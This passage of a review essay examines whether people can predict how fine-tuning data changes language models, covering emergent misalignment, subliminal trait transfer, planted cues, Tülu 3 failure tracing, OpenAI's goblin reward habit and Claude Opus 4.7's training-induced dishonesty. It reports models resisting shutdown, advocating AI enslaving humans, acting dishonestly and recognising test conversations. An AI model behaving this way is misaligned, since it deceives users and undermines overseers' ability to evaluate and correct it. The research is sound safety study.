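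How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group, which seems to conflict with the results for frequent chatbot users. However, the Czech participants reported any use of AI, while the experts in the other study used chatbots specifically to write and edit. The experts also read whole articles in English, which gave them many more chances to find a clue.

Newer results are mixed, and most concern people without special experience. In a Japanese survey described in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), people correctly identified only 31.5% of the human-written texts, while a statistical analysis of style was right about the same material 99.8% of the time. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two people looked for machine-written survey answers and did well, probably because the respondents didn't try to hide that they had used a chatbot. The two agreed fairly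 well on which answers were machine-written (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on how detailed each answer was (0.47). People may therefore agree about the source of a text but disagree about the features that reveal it.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably recognise machine-written news. Participants improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30, which would be a concern for a curator who plans to read hundreds of examples in one sitting. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so very few judgments concerned human text. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since 2,318 judgments is about two per person, but the stated minimum is five.

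Repetition alone may not help people much. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs of men and women from generated ones and were right 54% of the time. Those who tried again barely improved, though slower answers were more often right. Pavão chose the most convincing fakes, so the average is weak evidence of how well people spot ordinary generated pictures.

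Curators seldom get the kind of feedback that helped the Czech readers. After they approve an example, any evidence of a mistake usually appears only once someone has trained a model.

### Predicting a side effect from the data

The study by Ye and colleagues is the most direct test of whether people can foresee a dataset's effect on a model. Participants read fine-tuning datasets and guessed how each one had changed a small language model. The possible side effects had no obvious connection to the datasets' contents. For example, one dataset in the collection the team drew its test items from gives advice about leftover chicken, taco meat without cumin, and how to explain carrying the one in addition. After being trained on it, the model showed some sign of condoning drunk driving in 27 of 80 test answers.

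The team recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most of whom had a PhD or were studying for one. Each person read nine datasets of about 150 examples each. One of the nine was an attention check that openly displayed its behaviour, and the team excluded four people who got it wrong. The remaining 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets.

Participants first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the rest, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, they saw a list of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, writing as if in the nineteenth century and preferring academic careers. They chose one and said how confident they were. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples about a third of the time.

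The team had selected each dataset for one intended side effect and planned to accept only that answer. After the study, they found that many datasets caused several of the behaviours. So they trained two more models on each of the 64 datasets, tested them for all eight behaviours, and accepted any behaviour that appeared clearly in both. Accepting more answers made the test much easier to pass by luck.

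| Way of answering | Right if only the intended effect counts | Right if any effect of the dataset counts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model | 57% | 86% |
| Always choosing "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the study's figures. Training on 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown, so a person who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have beaten the researchers under the new scoring. The researchers had no way of knowing this, but it makes their 63% a poor measure of how much they understood. Their margin over random guessing is a better measure. It was 8 points under the original scoring and 13 under the new one, each uncertain by about seven points either way, so the researchers could foresee only a little.

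The same frequent answer inflated the language model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol made three attempts at each dataset, or 192 in total, and named the intended effect in 110 of them. In 64 of the other 82 it answered "resists shutdown", and the new scoring accepted 44 of those answers. Those 44 added 23 percentage points to the model's score, almost as much as its lead over the researchers under that scoring. The new scoring raised the researchers' score too, but the extra answers it accepted from them were spread over seven behaviours.

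The original scoring is better evidence that the model really was ahead. Resisting shutdown was the intended effect of eight of the 64 datasets. Even if the model got all eight right only because it gave that answer too often, it still named the intended effect in about half of its attempts at the other 56, where random guessing would succeed one time in eight. So the datasets contained information about their side effects, and the researchers failed to use most of it.

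The test was easier than a curator's job in one way, because participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list that included it, which a curator doesn't have. It was harder in another way, because the team had searched for datasets that look ordinary and whose effects are difficult to predict. The 64 datasets ranged from easy to hard for automated readers, and the researchers beat guessing by 24 points on the easiest and 5 points on the hardest. People might do better with data that nobody had selected for being misleading.

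A wrong guess also doesn't show why the participant got it wrong. Participants did not have to name a cue, so someone who missed the drunk-driving effect might have overlooked the relevant feature, or noticed it without knowing what it would do. In many cases they had also read only ten examples. One answer in the cooking dataset tells a tired cook that a shortcut is "No problem at all!", and a reader who already knows the side effect might blame that breezy tone. That guess depends on hindsight, because someone reading the answer for the first time would see only advice about sausages.

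The researchers at least had a sense of their own limits. They were right more often when they were more confident, and they described most of their answers as educated guesses. The inexperienced readers of machine-written articles, by contrast, were confident even though their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers learned the right answers only after finishing all their guesses, so the study can't show whether feedback would have improved their predictions of side effects.

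## Training experiments that plant a cue and measure what is learned

When a trained model does something odd, researchers often cannot tell which feature of the data caused the behavior. They can avoid this problem by planting a pattern whose relation to the right answer they know. They train one model on data with the pattern and another on the same data without it, so a consistent difference between the two must come from the pattern. They then test the first model on examples where the pattern is removed or moved to a wrong answer.

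Removing the planted pattern shows whether the model can do the task without it. Moving the pattern makes the intended skill and the shortcut give different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it relies on. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish them because both give the right answer there.

### A score beside the right option

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Every training answer was correct. A note beside the right option read "(Reward: 5)", and notes beside the others read "(Reward: 0)". The notes stand in for quality labels or scores from another model, which could end up in training text by accident. The study didn't measure how often that happens.

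When the high score moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of 300 test questions. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without scores chose it on 12% to 16%, and on up to 32% in other runs. The word in the note made almost no difference, as long as it was the same in training and testing. "Temperature" and the invented word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward", so the word didn't have to suggest quality.

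With the notes removed, the same models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, at most about eight points below the models that had never seen a score. A curator who tested them only on questions without the notes would find a modest loss at worst and could easily approve them.

The cue was in every training example, so a curator who read ten of them would see it. Anyone who approved this data would probably have noticed the scores and thought them harmless, which fits the explanation that people don't foresee a pattern's effect. But nobody in the study acted as a curator, so the study shows only what the models learned.

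Two variations used cues that are easier for a reader to miss. In one, the right option had a few extra descriptive words instead of the score. When these words moved to a wrong option, the model chose it 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without them. A question writer could easily create this cue by explaining the right option more fully than the others.

In the other variation, only 61 of 6,000 training questions had scores. One model trained on this set answered 48% of questions with a misleading score correctly, while a model trained without any scores answered 82% of a separate sample correctly. A curator who read 200 of the 6,000 questions would expect to see about two with scores and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. The results for both variations come from single training runs.

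Jia and Wu also trained one model by direct preference optimization, with the right letter as the chosen answer and a wrong letter as the rejected one. At two of three settings, a misplaced score often made the wrong letter the model's top choice. However, they could measure only the model's immediate ranking of the letters, not its finished answers.

The main finding is harder to interpret because a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no scores, chose the marked wrong option on 60% of questions. Language models may already tend to follow such notes, and ordinary question training may suppress that tendency. If so, the scored data partly preserved the tendency rather than creating it.

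### How reliable the cue has to be

In further runs, the score marked the right option in only some of the training questions and a random wrong option in the rest, but the answer the model had to learn was always correct. On a set of school science questions, a model trained with a score that was right half the time followed a misplaced score on 5% of test questions, compared with 95% for a model trained with a score that was always right. Without any score, their accuracy was 91% and 86%, so testing without the score would again have revealed little of the difference.

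In mathematics, by contrast, when the three models were trained on multiple-choice word problems, their accuracy without the score fell steeply as the score became more reliable.

| Training problems with the high score on the right option | Accuracy without any score, across three models |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81–87% |
| 90% | 67–81% |
| 95% | 62–71% |
| 98% | 53–61% |
| 100% | 32–41% |

An ordinary test on clean problems would have exposed the damage here. Jia and Wu don't know why the two kinds of question gave different results, because the example layout and training settings also differed. A curator therefore can't assume either way about whether a harmful cue will lower accuracy once it is gone.

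On the mathematics problems, the models began to follow the score strongly only when it was right about 90% of the time. Few natural cues are that reliable and also appear in every example, so the planted score probably has a much larger effect than a typical annotation artifact.

### Code with security flaws

The planted score seems to have had little effect on how the models behaved on unrelated subjects. Jia and Wu asked their models open-ended questions, and a judge model flagged none of the answers from the models trained with scores as harmful. Other datasets, though, change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data.

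In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with solutions that contained security flaws. The work dates from early 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarises it. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

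*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on the comparison datasets, which contained either secure code or insecure code presented as educational. If insecure code alone caused the effect, the educational version should have produced it too. The difference suggests that the model learned something from the situation, in which an assistant gives dangerous code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

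A reader with security training could find the flaws in the code and would expect a model trained on it to write more of them. It is much harder to predict that the training would also affect the model's answers about philosophy. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* was not surprised that fine-tuning could make a model write insecure code, but was surprised by how broad the effect was. The later experiments also produced this broad effect with other kinds of harmful data.

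This case is limited evidence about curators, though, because someone who recognised the flaws would probably reject the data for that reason alone, without having to predict its wider effects.

### Old names for birds

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described similar effects from data that looks harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that each asked for a species of bird and gave a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. Afterwards the model often behaved as if it were living in that century. It said the United States had 38 states and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers call this *weird generalization*.

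Other small datasets had similar effects. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia led a model to respond as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another dataset contained 90 personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless on its own, such as a taste for Wagner. After training on all 90, the model adopted his persona.

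A curator could read all 208 bird examples in well under an hour, and the old names are obvious, so sample size and inattention can't explain a failure to predict this effect. In the study by Ye and colleagues, machine learning researchers who tried to predict side effects did only slightly better than guessing.

Betley and colleagues suggest an explanation based on probability. Suppose that training shifts a model towards whichever character best accounts for the answers:

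P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

The first factor on the right is how likely the character is to give those answers, and the second is how readily the model adopts the character to begin with. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with obsolete bird names, so the data favours a nineteenth-century character. But a character who is modern about everything except birds would give the same answers, so the first factor is equal for these two and only the second can distinguish them. The second likely favours the nineteenth-century character, because the model was trained on many texts by people from that century and probably none by someone who is modern except when discussing birds.

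This explanation resembles the compression theory described earlier, in which a rule with a short description is preferred to a longer one that fits equally well. Betley and colleagues present it as an after-the-fact account and offer no general theory to predict a new dataset's effects. A curator who accepted it would still have to guess which characters are most natural for a model.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

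A reader can see what is unusual in the bird data, but in *subliminal learning* the training data contains no readable sign of what the model will pick up from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version later published in *Nature*.

The experiment used two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The researchers told the teacher, GPT-4.1, to love a certain animal or tree, had it produce numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. The student trained on the remaining numbers without seeing the teacher's instructions. It then named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

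The second student, which served as a control, had also trained on numbers from GPT-4.1, so training on number lists can't by itself explain the difference. In a related test, the teacher was a misaligned model, and its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this, and Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) state it in plain terms in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. If a student starts from the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as its teacher did, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

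The theorem covers only one tiny step and doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether its answers will change. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because a teacher that only has an extra instruction has the same weights as the student.

Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026), far more than anyone would read. Reading them all would probably not help. According to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait from the data, for instance by asking another language model to judge it, but none of their methods worked.

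### Whether the effect depends on one training method

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, but many researchers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction built from two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The *rank* r is the width of the thin tables, and α scales the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

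In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. They trained student models on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weak at the lowest and highest, and absent under full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty.

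In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed the finding that transfer rises and then falls as rank increases, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Low ranks need larger training steps than high ones, but the earlier team had compared all the ranks at a single step size. At that step size, the new team also found the rise and fall. When they chose the best step size for each rank, transfer was highest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased.

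The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also developed a strong preference for cats. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective than training on new ones.

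Feng and colleagues think that anything that makes it harder for a model to memorise individual examples pushes it towards one simple change that accounts for all of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. In support of this idea, penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect. Low-rank training and larger datasets are both ordinary choices, and a developer might make either one hoping to limit unwanted changes.

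The newer results refute the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA, but they don't show that subliminal learning is robust. The team picked the step sizes at which students expressed the preference most strongly, so their figures show how much of the preference can transfer rather than how much usually would. The newer results also don't overturn the finding about system prompts. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell which method produced the original GPT-4.1 results.

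For a curator, the dispute means that the same file of numbers can be harmless in one training run and change the model in another, and that inspecting the file alone can't show which will happen.

### How numbers could carry a preference

An early explanation for the transfer was that some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Later researchers found that transfer continued without such linked numbers, and traced most of it to rare positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers.

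These accounts show where the signal is in the data, but not how it becomes a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction to love cats acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. The instruction shifts everything the teacher writes, including the numbers it generates, and a student that learns to match those numbers acquires a similar shift. This shift leads the student to name cats when asked about animals.

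To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, and its numbers then passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. For four animals whose vectors had no effect when added directly to a model, training on numbers had no effect either. It also explains why the teacher and student must be related models, since different models represent cats by different internal directions.

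Other results are less consistent. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students copied a steering vector when the teacher had one, but not when it had only a written instruction. The two studies used different models and calculated the vectors differently, so they may not conflict. Blank and colleagues also reported that subliminal learning requires low-rank training and a particular kind of optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), but Feng and colleagues produced it without either when they used enough data.

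Some of what transfers is also too complex for a single steering vector to capture. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved from 27% to 44% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. Modified training raised the student's score to 60%, while the best steering vector they found reached only 49%.

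In another experiment, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names.

A student model often picks up only an approximate version of its teacher's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training a student on numbers from a teacher that prefers emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In three quarters of their tests, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

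A teacher's attitude can also fail to reach the student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. The students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

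Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between an animal and its numbers is essentially an accident of the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student share. If meaningful associations carried the signal, the noise should have weakened it, but the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in one model and 1.3 times as strongly in another. They also suggest that similar instructions need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results count against this suggestion, because related colours and animals tended to shift a teacher's numbers in similar ways.

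### Patterns that a reader could notice and patterns with no readable form

Failing to find a trace in a dataset doesn't prove that no reader could find one. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favors something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Filters remove every mention of the favored subject, and a judge model that is given the target removes even subtle hints. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces in those answers, and that people can often identify the traces by reading.

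These answers also affect students unrelated to the teacher, as expected if the text itself carries the meaning. Number lists mostly don't affect unrelated students, although Feng and colleagues saw them produce weak transfer between different models.

The numbers must contain some statistical difference, or training on them would have no effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), for example, a student model wrote its own lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model told to love a certain animal only scored them. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, though the effects were small.

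When scoring number lists, judges told to love some animals gave higher scores to larger numbers, and judges told to love others gave higher scores to smaller ones. A program could measure this easily, and an attentive person might even see it. But the pattern did not follow the animals' real sizes. The link between number size and animal exists only inside the model, so someone who noticed that the numbers ran large could not work out which animal the judges favoured.

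Researchers have instead recovered hidden traits from the trained model. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in a student's weights with the model's internal representations of 12,688 English words. The trait was the best match for 24 of 30 students and among the top ten for all 30. Egan and colleagues recovered traits without knowing what to look for, using the weight changes that several datasets from one teacher all produced. Both methods require training a model first.

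The four explanations for a missed pattern apply only to patterns that mean something to a reader. A more careful reader could notice the planted score, the insecure code and the old bird names, even if their effects were still surprising. In the number lists, a larger sample or closer attention would not reveal the connection to owls. The useful facts about such a list are which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and whether the student model shares its starting weights. The examples contain none of these facts, so a curator can know them only if somebody recorded them.

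## Case reports from released language models

In the training experiments, researchers planted a pattern and looked for its effect, but when a released model behaves oddly, investigators have to start from the behaviour and look for its cause in the data or rewards. Three accounts from 2026 describe such investigations. One concerns Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. The other two concern products of OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders know only what the companies have disclosed.

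### Finding odd behaviour in Tülu 3

The research institute Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. The first stage used about 940,000 prompts with example answers, which Ai2 assembled from many datasets. Later stages used preference data and reinforcement learning. More than a year after the release, Murray and colleagues searched the model for unwanted behaviour, then searched the data for the source of that behaviour.

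The first program, SURF, starts from a written description of one kind of failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. It picks up to five prompt features at random from a long list, such as being in Russian or about cars, and has a language model write a prompt with all of them. The model under test answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. In the next round, the program favours features from the highest-scoring prompts. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds of about 360 prompts each. The scoring instructions favour realistic requests, so the search doesn't just collect nonsense that would confuse any model.

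### Tracing an answer back to the data

A plain text search is sometimes enough to explain a failure. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search for "iPhone 13" found several training examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details of the phone. But investigators often don't know which feature of a prompt to search for, so the team built a second program, TURF, to suggest one.

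TURF first describes the whole dataset. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every answer, such as "provides code examples". The program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then uses these lists to sort the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, which puts "informal tone" and "casual register" in the same group.

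In the team's example of the next steps, a prompt asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer that included code. One judge model describes such an answer in ten phrases without being told what was wrong with it. A second judge, which is told, picks the three phrases that best account for the failure. The team split the work because a single judge tended to give useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

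For each chosen phrase, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data. It looks up the prompts for those answers and counts how often each group of prompt features appears among them. Finally, it identifies the failing prompt's features in the same way and picks the one with the highest count. For the mergesort prompt, "mentions a programming concept" scored 847 out of 1,000. The model had apparently learned to write code whenever programming came up, even if the user had ruled out code.

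TURF doesn't compare the count with how common the feature is in the rest of the data, so a feature of nearly all prompts would score highly for any behaviour. An investigator still has to check where else the feature occurs and, ideally, change the data and retrain the model.

### Formal words and mathematical notation

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary language questions with code when the prompt used elaborate vocabulary. TURF identified formal wording as the trigger, with a score of 831. A word count supported this, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. That dataset was meant to teach programming, and a request to elucidate an algorithm serves that purpose.

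One of the mathematics datasets caused a more harmful mistake. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of its answers use sympy, a software package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, but it learned to write the commands anyway and make up the results.

The team tested whether LaTeX was the trigger by adding it to problems from another source without changing their meaning. The model used sympy 50% more often and got fewer problems right. It did so even after Ai2's final stage of training, which one might expect to remove the habit because it rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

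Prompt layout had a similar effect on logic questions. In some of Tülu 3's training tasks, the model extracts a fact from a passage. These tasks use headings such as "Context:" and have one-word answers. When the team put 1,500 logic questions into that layout, without asking for short answers, the model's responses were 70% shorter on average and its score fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, did about as well with either layout, so the layout hadn't made the questions harder in general.

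### Denying real inventions

The clearest causal evidence involves a dataset called coconot, whose roughly 11,000 prompts train the model to push back when a user assumes something false. About 250 share a format in which the prompt asks, for example, when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

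Murray and colleagues trained a series of models on different numbers of these denials. They also varied the number of examples that asked about a real invention in the same format and answered normally. Removing denials or adding normal answers made the models less likely to reject real inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, as intended.

They then repeated the experiment without the rest of coconot, and the models rejected fewer true inventions overall. The other coconot prompts mention many kinds of false assumptions, but they had also made the models more likely to contradict people about inventions. Someone who inspected only the 250 denials would have missed part of the cause.

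Another experiment studied a habit of no practical importance. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and 93% of the training answers to such problems end the same way. When the team removed the phrase from the training answers, the model trained on them never used it.

The table shows how often a reader would see each pattern in a random sample of the first-stage data. It also includes 220 prompts that taught Tülu 3 who made it.

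| Pattern in the data | Approximate number of examples | Expected in a sample of 200 | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elucidate" in a prompt, mostly in one coding dataset | 2,000 | 0.4 | Answers formal wording with code |
| Denials of false inventions | 250 | 0.05 | Denies true inventions |
| Questions about Tülu 3's maker | 220 | 0.05 | Credits Ai2 with other companies' models |
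| LaTeX prompts in one mathematics dataset | 15,000 | 3 | Makes up results from sympy |
| "I hope it is correct" after two-part problems | Over 100,000 | Over 20 | Repeats the phrase |

Small samples could explain why a reader of the combined data would miss the first three patterns. They are a poorer explanation for coconot's own curators, who would see four or five denials in a sample of 200 from their dataset. Each denial is correct. The problem is that the dataset lacks examples about real inventions, and missing examples are easy to overlook.

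These experiments repeated only the first stage of post-training. Ai2 published versions of the model from each stage, and comparing them showed that later training strengthened some habits and weakened others without a clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them. The habits appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, most consistently in the smallest.

### Similar failures in closed models

The team also ran SURF on six closed models from late 2025 and found misplaced behaviour in all of them. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

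Small differences in wording could change Haiku's answer. In twenty tries each, it always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The team tried dozens of variations and could not find a rule that explained which ones failed.

Among the closed models, the share of SURF's final prompts that led the model to wrongly contradict a user ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 52% for Haiku 4.5, compared with 85% for Tülu 3. SURF had selected these prompts over many rounds for causing failures, so the figures don't show how often the models fail in normal use. Its list of prompt features also came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made that model's faults easier to find. When the team included the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer but still occurred.

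The closed models' failures resemble Tülu 3's, so unbalanced training data is a plausible cause. Haiku, for instance, could have learned from too many examples in which the user was wrong. But the team did not trace any of these failures to training examples, so the evidence for a common cause is indirect.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI wanted this style to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and it trained models with a reward for answers that fitted. The reward unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them. A reward plays a similar part to a dataset's labels because it marks which answers the model should repeat.

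The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

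Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time the company looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. If the models had just been following an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

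The instructions for the Nerdy style could explain some of this, since they called for playful language. To find out whether training had also contributed, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked.

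OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instructions to answers without them. It also described how reusing answers could strengthen the habit. An answer that mentions a goblin is rewarded, the model writes more answers like it, and some of those become fine-tuning examples for later training. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

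OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, about four months after the first clear sign. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy style. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

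There is good evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward to measure its effect. Some other part of training could also have caused the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions. The habit may also predate the company's first measurement. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a "gremlin" from GPT-4o in the blogger's own chats in November 2024 and a "goblin" in March 2025. One person's logs can't show how common the words were, but they suggest that the reward may have strengthened an existing habit. The blogger had noticed the pattern and assumed that OpenAI wanted the chatbot to sound young and relatable.

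OpenAI's staff and this blogger both noticed the goblins well before anyone explained them, but the staff thought they were minor and the blogger thought they were deliberate. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. Someone who approved such an answer as a training example would have had little reason to expect that a later model would need an instruction to stop mentioning goblins.

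### Business training for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May, describes a more serious side effect in much less detail. The company had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, which are other AI programs that try to cheat or exploit the model. Anthropic later found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

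The testing company Andon Labs reviewed how Opus 4.8 behaved in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a small retail business. It found no clear instances of the kind of misconduct it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 also did worse at business, falling for scams more easily and striking poorer deals. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore these skills while keeping the model honest.

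The word "contributed" leaves room for other causes. Anthropic said that it monitors how different training tasks affect a model's conduct, but it did not say which comparison revealed this effect, how large the effect was, or what the tasks contained. The difference between the two versions is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic may have changed other things. The loss of business skill at least fits the claim that the company removed training that had taught something useful.

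Dropping the training may also have made the model worse outside business. The system card reports that Opus 4.8 is somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi strongly suspects that this happened because the model was no longer trained against adversaries. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation, and it does not fit the different pattern he found when the model used a web browser.

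Training on business tasks may have made Opus 4.7 less honest because, as with the old bird names, the model learned a persona along with the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces this kind of side effect to the curator's intention, which shapes both the task and the persona the examples convey. Business tasks that rewarded profit might also have rewarded bluffing. This is only a guess about Opus 4.7, because Anthropic hasn't published the tasks and may have trained the model with rewards, whereas the paper's explanation concerns fine-tuning on examples.

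### Test conversations that a model can recognise

The same system card describes a pattern that Anthropic knew about and still couldn't remove. The company tests its models in simulated conversations written by another model, and has put a lot of work into making them realistic. To check how realistic they were, it showed Opus 4.8 a mixture of simulated and real sessions and asked how likely each was to be a test. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with tests that continued a real coding session with real tools.

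Anthropic thinks the simulated sessions contain subtle patterns of style and storytelling that are hard to keep out of machine-written text, even with detailed instructions. The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in its own material. Opus 4.8 distinguished real sessions from artificial versions of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

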